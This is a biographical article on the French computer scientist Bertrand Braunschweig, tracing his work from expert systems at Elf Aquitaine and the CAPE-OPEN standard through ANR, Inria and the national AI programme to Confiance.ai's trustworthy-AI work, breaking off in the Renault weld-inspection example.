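# Bertrand Braunschweig: a career in French AI research, from the petroleum industry to Confiance.ai

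## Training and industrial work: AI in the petroleum industry and the CAPE-OPEN standard

Bertrand Braunschweig (born 1954) is a French computer scientist. He spent nearly thirty years in and around the oil industry, where he built simulation software and programs that reason from expert knowledge. He also led the European projects behind CAPE-OPEN, a set of standard software interfaces that let chemical process simulators from different makers use each other's components. In 2006 he moved into the funding and management of public research. He later became scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for systems whose failure can kill people or cause a mission or business to fail.

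| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve years, ending by 1990 | Developer and manager of simulation and knowledge-based systems | Elf Aquitaine, a French oil company |
| By 1990 to 2006 | Head of the AI and statistics group, later expert director | IFP, the French Petroleum Institute, a public research body, now IFP Energies nouvelles |
| 1998–2002 | President | AFIA, the French Association for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society |
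| 2001–2004 | President | CO-LaN, the body that maintains the CAPE-OPEN standard |
| 2006–2011 | Head of research programmes; from January 2009, head of the computing and communications department | ANR, the national agency that funds research through competitive calls |
| 2011–2015 | Director of the Rennes centre, then adviser on AI to the institute's president | Inria, the national research institute for digital science |
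| Early 2016 to early 2019 | Director of the Saclay centre | Inria |
| From December 2018 | Coordinator of the research part of France's AI plan | Inria, which ran that part of the plan |
| Programme of 2021–2024 | Scientific coordinator | Confiance.ai |

Most of the later dates come from the OECD profile page *Bertrand Braunschweig*. The Confiance.ai title comes from *Braunschweig Bertrand*, an author page from Futuribles, a French foresight centre.

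### Education and first employer

Braunschweig trained as an engineer in information technology at the school now called ENSIIE. He then earned a doctorate in computer science at Université Paris-Dauphine and a habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (Paris VI). His biographies list the same qualifications, without dates or thesis subjects.

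The entry for *Braunschweig, Bertrand* in VIAF, a library catalogue, includes a French title on aids to interpreting dynamic simulations, applied to chemical kinetics, which would fit his early work. But he may not have written it, because the catalogue does not separate works he wrote from works he supervised or examined. The same entry includes a title on anomaly detection in particle detector data, which is far from anything he is known for.

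The OECD profile refers only to "the petroleum industry" for the years before IFP. According to a conference biography, *Keynote Speakers*, Braunschweig spent twelve years at Elf Aquitaine, managing and developing dynamic simulation and knowledge-based systems. The biography gives no start or end date, but he was publishing from IFP by 1990, so he must have joined Elf by about 1978.

### System dynamics and knowledge-based systems

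System dynamics is a way of modelling things that change over time through stocks, flows and feedback. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the liquid in a tank, and flows fill or drain it. Suppose liquid enters at a constant rate *a* and leaves at a rate proportional to the amount *S* already there. Then

dS/dt = a − kS

and a computer can follow the tank in small time steps:

S(t + Δt) = S(t) + Δt · (a − kS(t))

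If the inflow is 10 cubic metres an hour, *k* is 0.1 per hour and each step lasts one hour, a tank that starts empty holds 10 cubic metres after the first step, 19 after the second and 27.1 after the third. The volume levels off at a/k, or 100 cubic metres. The second term provides the feedback, because a fuller tank drains faster. Real models join dozens of such equations, and the loops between them make the overall behaviour hard to predict without running the model. Braunschweig wrote a book in French about this kind of simulation on microcomputers, *La simulation sur micro-ordinateur*.

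A simulation of this kind produces curves, and someone must then interpret what they mean for the plant. Knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from facts and rules written down by experts, suited that task. Their defining feature was that they kept knowledge separate from the algorithms that use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Oilfield* (Smith, 1990), a keynote from the oil-services company Schlumberger, described AI as the building of such systems. An engineer might enter the rule "if pressure falls while the pump is running, suspect a leak". A general-purpose program, the inference engine, then matches such rules against the current facts, adds any conclusions that follow, and repeats the process. Engineers can correct the system by editing a rule, and the chain of rules it applied serves as an explanation.

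In data-driven AI, a neural network adjusts numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, so experts do not have to put rules into words. However, the network needs enough examples, and people cannot read the reasons for its outputs from its weights.

### What AI did for oil companies

Braunschweig's earliest documented work at IFP is a survey of the whole field. During 1989 the institute questioned about a hundred people who were applying AI to petroleum or wanted to, in France, elsewhere in Western Europe, in North America and in Brazil. It collected more than 150 questionnaires on individual applications and more than 30 on organisations. Braunschweig (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Petroleum World*, reported hundreds of projects, with far more in exploration and production than in refining. Some of the expert systems were already famous, among them Schlumberger's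 Dipmeter Advisor and Elf Aquitaine's Drilling Advisor. (No source names Braunschweig among the builders of the Elf system.)

The organisations that answered had put about a thousand person-years into AI. Braunschweig judged that he had reached roughly half of those active in the regions covered, and estimated the industry's total spending over ten years at 2 to 3 billion francs. The estimate assumes that the firms he missed spent about as much as the others, but a survey carried out partly at specialist meetings will tend to reach enthusiasts. By his account, the industry's crisis in the late 1980s cut research budgets and closed or shrank some AI teams, but it also led to new projects, because companies now had to find and refine oil with fewer and less experienced staff.

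Accounts differed on how much of this work reached daily use. Braunschweig wrote that companies had often finished their projects and that engineers then used the results. Rob Milne, whose firm Intelligent Applications sold expert systems, opened a European conference on petroleum AI in October 1991 by asking why so much effort had led to so few applications (Milne 1992, in *Petroleum Applications*). Braunschweig's evidence came largely from people describing their own projects, which is a reason to give Milne's complaint some weight.

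Braunschweig co-edited two volumes titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Petroleum Industry*, both based largely on conference papers. Most chapters in the first, by Braunschweig and Day (1995), extend papers from meetings in Dallas and Aberdeen. Most of those in the second, by Braunschweig and Bremdal (1996), extend papers from a meeting in Lillehammer in September 1995. The first half of the 1995 volume, "Symbolic AI", covers data interpretation, automated planning and reasoning from models of equipment. The second, "Computational AI", covers neural networks, genetic algorithms (which breed better solutions from a population of candidates) and fuzzy expert systems, whose rules accept degrees of truth such as "fairly hot". Both halves include a chapter on hybrids of these techniques. Similarly, *How artificial intelligence impacts E P productivity*, an article in *World Oil*, predicted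 that progress would come from combining techniques, and ranked expert systems as the most mature and genetic algorithms as the least. Braunschweig's contribution as editor was to select and assemble other people's results, so the volumes are evidence of his standing in the field more than of discoveries of his own.

In *Alexip*, Cauvin, Braunschweig, Galtier and colleagues (1992) describe a system they designed to help operators run units that use Alphabutol, an IFP process that makes 1-butene by joining ethylene molecules in pairs. Coupled to a dynamic simulator, the system first assesses the state of the process at a given moment. It then works out which measures would keep the unit at its best operating point or bring it back there.

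The difficult part, between those two steps, is identifying the cause of a change. If the reactor is getting hotter, the cooling may have weakened, or the ethylene feed may have risen and increased the heat of reaction. The temperature reading is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. *Graphical Knowledge Representation In The Alexip System For Petrochemical Process Supervision* (Cauvin and Braunschweig, 1993) describes how Alexip uses a graphical representation of knowledge to identify which events are driving a change before it recommends a correction.

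Alexip stored its knowledge of the plant as facts that process experts could read, and applied general rules to them in second-order logic. Such rules can range over properties and relations as well as objects, so one rule can serve for many kinds of fact. The designers wanted engineers to be able to add knowledge easily, or move the system to another process, without rebuilding the reasoning.

An older IFP program, *OPUS* (1987), also combined rules with numerical models, but in a different way. It helped engineers choose an activation method for an oil field, which is a way to raise oil when natural pressure no longer lifts it well enough. Its expert system contained the specialists' knowledge and selected which conventional programs to run, and those programs calculated the technical and economic merits of each option.

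### CAPE-OPEN

Before building or altering a chemical plant, engineers can use a process simulator to predict how it will behave. They draw a flowsheet, a diagram of units such as reactors and distillation columns joined by streams, and the program calculates the flow, temperature, pressure and composition of each stream.

In the mid-1990s three companies dominated the market for these programs, and their products were incompatible. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, each simulator had its own strengths, so a company needed more than one to get good results, along with in-house software that held its private know-how, and connecting them all was slow and expensive. A university or small firm with an excellent model of one piece of equipment also had no easy way to connect it to the simulators that industry used. The proposed remedy was "component software"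 with published interfaces, which would let an engineer assemble one simulation from parts by several makers.

An interface here is an agreed list of functions that one program may call in another, with the form of the data that passes between them. CAPE-OPEN (the first half stands for computer-aided process engineering) defines several kinds:

- Unit operations: how a simulator connects streams to a model of a single piece of equipment, sets its parameters and runs it.
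- Thermodynamic and physical properties: how a program obtains densities, enthalpies or the split between gas and liquid for a given mixture.
- Numerical solvers: how a program hands a system of equations to an outside routine and gets the solution back.

A recent example comes from IFP Energies nouvelles, which has its own software for designing multiphase pumps. These pumps push oil and gas through one line without separating them first. *Leveraging CAPE-OPEN for enhanced multiphase pump design and process simulation* (Caries, 2025) describes connecting the software to a CAPE-OPEN unit-operation interface so that engineers can include a pump design in a complete process simulation. A simulator from another maker would use such a pump roughly as follows:

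1. The engineer places the pump on the flowsheet and joins it to an inlet and an outlet stream. The simulator loads the component and attaches each stream to one of its ports.
2. The simulator calls the component's validation function, which checks, for example, that the engineer has connected every port and set an outlet pressure.
3. When the calculation reaches the pump, the simulator calls its calculation function.
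4. The component reads the flow, composition, temperature and pressure of the inlet stream. Through the property interface it requests densities and the proportion of gas, and a thermodynamic package, possibly from a third maker, computes them.
5. The component works out the power required and the condition of the fluid leaving the pump, writes that condition to the outlet stream, and returns control to the simulator.

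If a later unit sends material back upstream, the simulator repeats the calculations until the values stop changing. The simulator never needs the pump's source code, so the maker can keep its methods secret. The standard covers only the exchange between the simulator and the pump model, so it does not improve a poor model.

Braunschweig joined in 1996, just after the European Commission had rejected a first proposal, when it was unclear whether the partners would stay together for another. The next submission succeeded, and the project began in January 1997 with Braunschweig as its leader, as CO-LaN's management board recalled in its farewell to him. By May 1999 the partners could demonstrate working prototypes at a conference in Budapest, according to CO-LaN's *Synthesis Report* (1999).

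A second project, Global CAPE-OPEN, ran from July 1999 to March 2002, again under Braunschweig's management. CO-LaN lists the software vendors Aspen Tech, Hyprotech and Simsci among the participants. They had to agree on interfaces that would make it easier for customers to combine their products with those of rivals. BASF, BP, ICI, Norsk Hydro and his former employer Elf took part as industrial users, and universities from Trondheim to Barcelona also participated. A smaller project, GCO-Support, followed from June 2001 to May 2003 with a budget of €310,930. According to CO-LaN, it spread the standard through events, a newsletter, a website and a users' network, and its partners included Dow and Mitsubishi Chemical. Braunschweig also managed COGents, a related European project on software agents that would find and match suitable components.

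In its farewell, the board credits him with a "pivotal role" and praises his patience, good humour and understanding of how Brussels works. Farewell tributes tend to be warm, but the sequence of events supports this one, since the proposal failed before he arrived and succeeded afterwards. Many people contributed to the technical content. Under the project plan, consultants and universities would formulate the standards, industrial users would supply the requirements, and vendors would make sure the results were practical. Braunschweig's role was to keep this group working together through two large projects.

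Global CAPE-OPEN also set up the CAPE-OPEN Laboratories Network (CO-LaN), a self-funded body that took charge of the standard as European money ran out. Braunschweig was its first president. CO-LaN's pages give different dates for his departure. The board's farewell lists him as president until 2004 and a board member until 2007, while a member profile lists him as chairman until mid-2007. The farewell is more reliable because the board wrote it as he left, and the profile probably merges the two roles. He received the CAPE-OPEN 2010 Award. CO-LaN still maintains the standard, and Caries gave the talk on pumps at its annual meeting in Ghent in October 2025. Engineers at IFP Energies nouvelles, at least, were still writing new software for CAPE-OPEN almost three decades after the first project began.

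### President of AFIA

Braunschweig was also president of AFIA for four of the CAPE-OPEN years, from 1998 to 2002 according to his conference biography. The association's April 2002 bulletin still listed him as president (AFIA, 2002). The October issue listed Marc Schoenauer of Inria as president and Braunschweig as an ordinary committee member (AFIA, 2002).

French researchers created AFIA in 1989 to prepare for IJCAI, a major international AI conference held in Chambéry in 1993. In 2002 it had about 300 members, including academics, industrial engineers, students and artists. It published a bulletin, ran specialist groups on multi-agent systems and machine learning, and represented French AI to the government and the European federation of AI societies. During Braunschweig's presidency, it started a biennial week of AI conferences, held at Palaiseau in 1999 and Grenoble in 2001. It launched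 a free electronic journal in early 2002 and organised that summer's European AI conference in Lyon. AFIA was a volunteer society, and the bulletins do not describe his part in these activities separately.

The April bulletin also describes French AI research as excellent, but taken up by French industry far less than it could be. It describes SACHEM, a knowledge-based system that the steelmaker Usinor used to monitor its production, as one of the largest industrial AI projects in the world. Because of this low uptake, AFIA backed the RNTL, a national network that supported software projects through regular calls for proposals. After leaving the presidency, Braunschweig took on editing a special issue of the bulletin, planned for January 2003, on how much AI the RNTL projects contained.

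## Funding and directing public research: ANR, Inria and the national AI programme

In 2006 Braunschweig left IFP for ANR. The government had created the agency a year earlier, and its calls covered all fields of research, whereas the RNTL's covered only software. Public laboratories' own institutions paid their permanent staff, and ANR funded what a specific project needed in addition, such as equipment, travel, doctoral students and researchers on short contracts. According to ANR's *Programmation 2010 de l'Agence Nationale de la Recherche* (2009), the plan for its 2010 calls, the agency's budget was only 8% of public research spending, but that was enough of an incentive to move laboratories towards new national priorities.

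### How ANR turned priorities into projects

ANR's *Annual Report 2009* describes the route from a priority to a funded project:

1. Eight planning boards, with 201 members from universities, research bodies, industry and civil society, considered suggestions from ministries, companies and laboratories. They advised ANR on which programmes to start, keep or end.
2. ANR published a call for proposals. A programme typically issued calls for three years.
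3. At least two outside experts reviewed each proposal in writing. ANR kept their names secret.
4. A panel of researchers sorted the proposals into "recommended", "acceptable" and "not recommended", and drew up a short list.
5. A steering committee turned the short list into a final recommendation, and ANR took the decision.
6. ANR followed the projects through reports and seminars, and used what it learned to plan later programmes.

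In 2009 the agency received 6,036 proposals and funded 1,334. The average project had about three partners, lasted 38 months and received €487,400.

Braunschweig first headed several programmes at ANR, which his OECD profile does not name, and in January 2009 took over the department for information and communication technology (ICT), one of eight scientific departments. Programme directors were typically senior scientists, often part-time, who later went back to a laboratory. Because outside panels ranked the proposals, programme directors and department heads had more influence over the subjects of the calls than over who won them. ANR did not run every call itself. The Unité support Calcul Intensif managed calls on high-performance computing, while ANR set the rules and kept the final decision, according to the unit's slides (2009), which list Braunschweig as head of the ICT department.

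The 2010 plan lists six programmes in his department:

- Arpège, on embedded systems and large infrastructures
- Verso, on future networks and services
- Contint, on digital content and interaction
- Cosinus, on design and simulation
- RTB, on basic technological research
- CHIST-ERA, a joint programme with other European funding agencies

None had AI in its title, so AI researchers had to fit their projects under one of these headings or apply to the open calls, where applicants chose their own subjects.

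Those open calls took 25% of ANR's funding for calls in 2008 and 35% in 2009, and the agency planned to raise the share to 50% in 2010. Academic researchers had pressed for this, arguing that good research depends on the freedom to choose a subject. ANR acknowledged that others thought targeted calls were better at encouraging innovation. It expected to close some targeted programmes to fund the increase.

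One of the programmes that ended was Cosinus, the closest to Braunschweig's own past in simulation. CSCI, a strategic committee on high-performance computing, protested. Its *Point sur l'activité 2009* describes the cut in targeted support as regrettable, especially for projects that joined laboratories with industry, at a time when the field had too few researchers. Its *Rapport n°3 du Comité Stratégique du Calcul Intensif* adds that the subject had little visibility within ANR outside one programme on numerical methods. The committee was defending its own field's funding. Neither document names Braunschweig, and the shift applied to the whole agency, so it is hard to attribute to one head of department.

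### Directing two Inria centres

Braunschweig moved to Inria in 2011. The institute carries out its research in small project teams, each with a leader, a stated programme and a limited life. National management creates and closes the teams after evaluation. A centre director can propose new teams, and also allocates local staff and money, runs the support services and deals with the region's universities and companies. The teams decide how to do their research.

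The first centre he directed was Rennes. RNSR's *Centre Inria de l'Université de Rennes* (2022), an entry in the national register of research structures, gives two starting dates for him, 19 September and 1 October 2011. It lists his predecessor, Patrick Bouthemy, as director until 30 September, so the handover probably lasted about twelve days. Braunschweig's term ended on 30 September 2015.

Inria's *Rennes Bretagne Atlantique research center* (2012), a set of slides from June of that year, reports that the centre had 680 people in 33 research teams and eight support units, and more than 150 industrial partnerships. Its three scientific priorities were images and multimodal data, reliable and secure software, and large distributed systems. Braunschweig had been in post for only nine months, so he may have inherited these priorities.

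He also advised Inria's president on AI, apparently between the two directorships, though the profile's wording allows for an overlap with his time at Rennes. He then directed the Saclay centre, south of Paris, from early 2016 to early 2019. His biographies list these posts but do not describe any decisions he made in them.

### The white paper and the book

Inria published the first edition of its white paper on AI in 2016. In *AI@INRIA*, Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) credit Braunschweig with the second edition, published in 2020, and count 65 contributing researchers. With that many contributors, his task resembled his editing of the petroleum volumes, but the subject was now a whole institute's work. According to Schoenauer and Lefèvre, 58 of Inria's roughly 200 teams worked directly on AI, and at least half had some connection with it.

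The same presentation sets out the problems Inria wanted to solve. The list probably owes something to the white paper, although the slides do not say so. In machine learning it includes learning from little data, learning without labelled examples, and carrying over what a system has learned to a new task. A separate group covers trust:

- explainability, transparency and fairness;
- robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not upset the result;
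- verification, or checking that a system has a stated property;
- certification, the formal approval that a regulated industry needs before it can use a system.

Schoenauer and Lefèvre again list validation and certification, "for critical systems" and for trust, among the problems common to all of AI. They add that AI is often only a small part of a larger system. An engineer who certifies a train or an aircraft has to consider the whole machine, and Braunschweig later took up this kind of problem at Confiance.ai.

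He also edited *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021) with Malik Ghallab, a French researcher in robotics and automated planning. The book grew out of the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, a conference in Paris in October 2019. Its essays are mostly about the social consequences of AI.

### The national AI research programme

In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI to the government, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy with €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022. Ministers launched the research part on 28 November 2018 and chose Inria to coordinate it. They wanted France to be among the world's top five countries in AI expertise and first in Europe for AI research.

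Braunschweig became coordinator in December 2018, according to his OECD profile. Inria's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019), his slides for an AFIA event that April, gives his title as director of the mission. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's court of auditors, dates Inria's mandate to June 2019. The state may have formalised the mandate then, since Inria had already been doing the work for months.

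The programme had six lines of action. The plans in the table below come from the launch document, *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2018), and from Braunschweig's slides. The results come from the Cour des comptes and from *National AI research strategy*, ANR's account of its work in 2019.

| Line of action | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
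| National network | €100 million for a few interdisciplinary AI institutes, the 3IA | Four institutes with 150 research chairs |
| Talent | €20 million for 40 chairs outside the institutes; €20 million for doctorates | 43 chairs; 274 doctoral contracts from the 2019 call |
| ANR projects | €100 million by 2022 | €17.6 million for about 40 projects in the 2019 general call |
| Computing | More than €170 million, jointly with the European Commission | Jean Zay supercomputer, in service from 2019 |
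| Research with companies | €65 million from the state | About €160 million spent by two networks of applied research institutes, 2018–2022 |
| International cooperation | €3 million a year for joint calls with Germany | Joint calls, and a 2020 agreement between Inria and the German AI centre DFKI |

The three sums in the first two rows add up to €140 million, less than a tenth of the national strategy. In September 2019 the strategy's national coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, told a parliamentary office that about €700 million of the €1.5 billion was for research, some €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019)). The Cour des comptes counted much less for research, with €445 million planned and €588 million committed, out of €1,527 million planned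 and €1,272 million committed for the whole strategy. Part of the gap must come from what each count includes. But the auditors found that officials had not tracked the money rigorously and had great difficulty reconstructing consistent figures, so none of these sums is exact.

As coordinator, Inria was to propose actions, coordinate the organisations that carried them out, give scientific advice and lead the network of institutes. The launch document provided for a dedicated programme office at Inria, a strategic committee with the other national research bodies, an international review committee and a yearly report to ministers. Other bodies handled most of the funding and equipment. ANR ran the calls and signed the contracts, the national computing agency GENCI bought the supercomputer, and the research organisation CNRS operated it. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies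 directly involved in the strategy, whose roles were not always defined. Braunschweig knew ANR's procedures from having worked there, which must have helped, but he had to rely largely on persuasion, as he had with the vendors and users of CAPE-OPEN.

### How the 3IA institutes were chosen

Twelve groups applied in autumn 2018. On 6 November the state named four finalists, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. They submitted full projects in February 2019, and all four won after appearing before an international jury on 11 April.

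The important cut therefore came in November, a month before Braunschweig became coordinator. Inria had an interest in the outcome, since it initially led the Paris institute, PRAIRIE, while also coordinating the network. The international jury offered some protection against a conflict of interest. No source describes Braunschweig as taking part in the preselection, and Paris-Saclay University, which neighboured the Inria centre he then directed, was not among the finalists.

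Each institute combined money from public institutions, ANR and companies. ANR puts the four institutes' total subsidy from the state's investment programme at €74.5 million. Most of the scientific effort went into chairs, which give a researcher several years of funding for a team. PRAIRIE had 48 chairs, Nice 47, Grenoble 31 and Toulouse 24. In a separate call for chairs outside the institutes, 30 experts from 13 countries chose 43 of 173 applications.

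Pailhès acknowledged to the parliamentary office that the chairs were worth €250,000 to €1 million per researcher, while the biggest names in the United States or Canada could expect €5 million to €20 million. The chairs could strengthen teams already in France but were unlikely to attract many stars from abroad. In the end, only 8% of the institutes' chairs were international.

### What the auditors found

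*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the Ministère de l'Économie's press kit for the strategy's second phase, describes the first phase as a success that kept scientific talent in France and attracted foreign laboratories. It does not separate the programme's effect from that of the worldwide boom in AI. Some of the companies it names, including Google, Facebook and DeepMind, were already on the ministry's list of new or enlarged French laboratories at the launch in November 2018, before the research programme could have had any effect.

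The Cour des comptes examined the research and higher-education parts of the strategy in April 2023, while it was still under way (Sorbonne Université, *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy*, 2023), and returned to the subject in November 2025. Both times it concluded that prioritising research had done some good. According to the later report's summary of the 2023 evaluation, the priority had kept France from falling behind and had begun to organise a subject that French institutions had not treated as a separate discipline. Inria estimates that over four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained over 13,000 people a year. Inria is the coordinator, so these figures are not independent.

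The Jean Zay supercomputer is the most tangible result. It opened with a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second, when the American machine Summit had 200. Jean Zay reached 37 petaflops by June 2022, but French demand exceeded the available computing time after every extension. Academic teams could use it free of charge if they published their results. BigScience, an international project, used it to train the language model Bloom, which the auditors rate as similar in performance to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same period. They add that nobody brought together the companies and money needed to turn Bloom into a product like ChatGPT.

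The auditors' criticism of the 3IA selection is more serious. The jury gave more weight to the quality of the projects on paper than to the strength of the institutions behind them, and the auditors think this may have led it to pass over a major university such as Paris-Saclay. The state signed the institutes' agreements only in summer 2020, and the institutes were not really working until 2021, by which time some of the research plans risked being out of date. Long-term funding was also uncertain. In *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a parliamentary question to the research minister, Pradal raised the future of the Nice institute.

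The strategy set aside €128 million for higher education below doctoral level but committed none of it. Officials also gradually stopped collecting the indicators that would have shown whether the strategy was working. Pailhès had said in 2019 that the government was designing some of these with Inria. The auditors do not say who let the indicators lapse, and they do not mention Braunschweig in their account of the research programme.

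Rankings do not help much in judging the result. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, which would meet the target set in 2018. But a jump of eight places in a year is too sudden to reflect institutes the jury chose in 2019. The second phase of the strategy and the rise of French generative-AI companies also came between that selection and the jump.

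Braunschweig can fairly be credited with starting the coordination by presenting the programme to researchers and companies, setting up Inria's side of it and bringing the institutes into a network. During this period, ANR and Inria also began mapping all the projects funded under the plan. The choice of institutes, the size of the budget and the delays in signing agreements depended mainly on ministers, juries and other agencies.

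### The programme after Braunschweig

His OECD profile does not say when he stopped being coordinator. By early 2025 Fabien Le Voyer was director of Inria's AI programme, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). Inria kept the coordinating role, and in April 2024 the state renewed its mandate and added higher education, which the first phase had left undone. The institute now coordinates through a "programme agency", one of several the government has created for different fields of research. The Cour des comptes' *Les agences de programme* (2025) treats these agencies as a partial answer to weak strategic direction in public research.

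In the second phase, the state chose nine "AI Clusters" for research and teaching, with €360 million between them. They include the four original 3IA institutes, now under another name, and Paris-Saclay, which received €20 million, the same as Nice and Toulouse. The delays continued, as the state announced the clusters in November 2021 but committed the first money only in late 2024. Inria also runs a €73 million research programme on AI, including trustworthy AI, with CNRS and the atomic energy commission CEA.

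In February 2025 the government announced a third phase, aimed particularly at getting companies to use AI. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025), a government document, credits the strategy pursued since 2018 with making France a champion of AI. According to the auditors, the state planned about €2.58 billion for the first two phases and had committed about €2.1 billion of it by the end of June 2025. The clusters aim to produce more than 100,000 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from fewer than 40,000 in 2023. ANR plans to measure their results for the first time in 2026.

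## Scientific coordination of Confiance.ai

Braunschweig then returned to industrial engineering as scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust), a programme that developed methods and software for using AI in critical systems such as aircraft and driverless cars. The programme had the largest budget of any technological research programme in the 2018 national strategy, according to its launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021).

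### The Grand Défi

Confiance.ai was part of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of public investment programme aimed at breakthrough technologies. This one was meant to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. Julien Chiaroni directed the Grand Défi from the SGPI, the government's investment secretariat.

Chiaroni (2021) explained in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* why industry needed Confiance.ai. Deep learning had produced the recent progress in AI, but engineers could neither explain what a trained network did nor guarantee that it would work. Errors matter more in a driverless car, which can kill someone if it misreads the road, than in a program that recommends films. Like Schoenauer and Lefèvre at Inria, Chiaroni wanted engineers to certify the whole system, including its data and electronics, and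 not just the algorithm.

He also asked how anyone could run enough tests, and a short calculation shows the difficulty. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If *p* is one in a million, this chance drops to 5% only after about three million tests. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million tests that resemble real use, without a single failure. Chiaroni wanted engineers to collect evidence throughout the design, so that they would need fewer tests at the end, and to rely more on simulation. But a regulator has little reason to accept simulated tests until somebody has shown that the simulator is accurate.

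The Grand Défi had three pillars. Confiance.ai was the technology pillar and supplied methods and tools for building systems. The second pillar dealt with evaluating applications, and the third with the standards and regulation that lead to certification. A certifier needs all three. For example, a tool can measure how often a blurred photograph misleads a classifier, but a standard has to set the highest acceptable rate. The government also hoped the results would help companies comply with the AI Act, the European regulation then in preparation.

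### Partners and leaders

The 13 founding partners were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX). SystemX, a technological research institute near Paris, set up and managed the programme. The budget was €45 million for 2021 to 2024, of which the state provided €30 million. Work began in January 2021, six months before the official launch. Calls for start-ups and smaller firms followed, and by 2024 there were nearly fifty partners.

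Several people held senior roles:

| Role | Holder | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the Grand Défi | Julien Chiaroni, SGPI | July 2021, October 2022 |
| Scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai | Bertrand Braunschweig | October 2022 |
| Chair of the steering committee | Emmanuelle Escorihuela | July 2021 |
| Chair of the steering committee | Juliette Mattioli, Thales | March 2024 |
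| Chair of the executive committee | Fabien Mangeant, Air Liquide | March 2024 |

The later names come from CEA List's conference agenda, *Confiance.ai Days* (2022), and IRT SystemX's announcement of the programme's results, *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

Braunschweig's biographies give no start or end date for the post, and his OECD profile ends with the national AI plan. The firmest evidence is the conference agenda, which lists him as scientific coordinator on 6 October 2022, when he and Chiaroni introduced the second day. The 2024 announcement quotes Mattioli and Mangeant but does not mention him, so it is unclear whether he was still coordinator by then.

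No source sets out Braunschweig's duties as scientific coordinator, and he probably had less to do with the programme's overall design than the title suggests. The partners drew up the roadmap over nine months. Braunschweig may have taken part in the planning, but the surviving documents credit the partners as a group. In February 2021, a month after work began, Mattioli and Gelin (2021) were already presenting the three pillars, the budget and the branches of engineering that the programme would cover. François Terrier of CEA, who later wrote about the programme with Braunschweig, had led the development of CEA's own programme on trustworthy AI since 2019, according to his biography in *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023).

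### From data to deployment

The best account of the early work is by Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022), in *The wall of safety for AI*. (The title refers to one of five obstacles that Braunschweig thought could halt AI.) They organised the programme around the four stages of building a machine-learning component, which an inspection system for welds can illustrate:

1. Data management: engineers collect photographs of good and bad welds, label them and check that they cover the conditions in the factory.
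2. Model learning: they choose a type of network and train it on the photographs.
3. Verification: they check whether the trained network has the required properties, using photographs it has not seen before.
4. Deployment: they install it on the production line, perhaps on a computer with little memory, and monitor its behaviour.

A further strand of work, on engineering and certification methods, was common to all four. Confiance.ai divided the tasks among seven projects. By October 2022, each project had two leaders; Rodolphe Gelin of Renault, for example, co-led the one on characterising and qualifying trustworthy AI.

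The programme also kept a list of more than 40 scientific and technical challenges, which changed as work progressed. They fell into three categories:

- System engineering, including robustness, verification, monitoring, and running AI on small embedded computers.
- Learning data, including how to prepare data and what to do when there is too little.
- Human interaction, with separate attention to designers, certifiers and end users.

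One challenge was to build a component that monitors whether it is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a function is designed to work. For example, if a camera's ODD requires light between 300 and 1,000 lux, the component could raise an alert when the light falls to 350 and stop giving verdicts below 300. Light is easy to measure, but no single sensor reading shows that a scene, such as a road with an unfamiliar object on it, differs from everything in the training data. The subjects of the 52 papers in *Confiance.ai Days 2022. Booklet of articles & posters* (2022) include out-of-distribution detection, the attempt to recognise such inputs.

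Trust can also cover fairness, privacy and environmental impact. Braunschweig and colleagues acknowledged that in the first phases "trustworthy" in practice meant "safe". This narrowed the problem to something engineers could test, but postponed questions such as protection against cyberattacks.

### What counted as a use case

The companies brought problems from their own products. A use case qualified only if it involved a feature that already used AI and some authority, possibly a manager inside the company, had objected to that feature. The programme also needed access to the data or knowledge base, and the person responsible for the product had to help judge the proposed methods. The company had to be open about its source code, its training data and the way it had developed and validated the feature.

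These conditions were hard to meet because data and network designs can be trade secrets. A company could substitute public data or a well-known network, but the researchers would then lack the development history that a certifier wants. The first set of cases nevertheless included road scenes from Valeo, aerial photographs from Airbus, and industrial inspection at Renault and Safran. Airbus also supplied a case based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network replaces a very large look-up table.

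Two kinds of case fell outside the rules. The first involved smart cameras, which carmakers buy from suppliers who do not reveal the code or the training data. Braunschweig and colleagues expected to help carmakers more with good questions for the supplier than with technical tools. The second involved companies that would not share their cases but could try the tools privately. Braunschweig and colleagues considered these cases almost more useful than the shared ones, because they would show whether the methods worked on problems they were not designed for. These private trials are a fair test for the company, although outsiders cannot check the results.

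### The Renault welds

Renault had trained a neural network to judge from photographs whether welds on a vehicle's chassis were sound. It was meant to help a human inspector. The network classified the photographs very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it.

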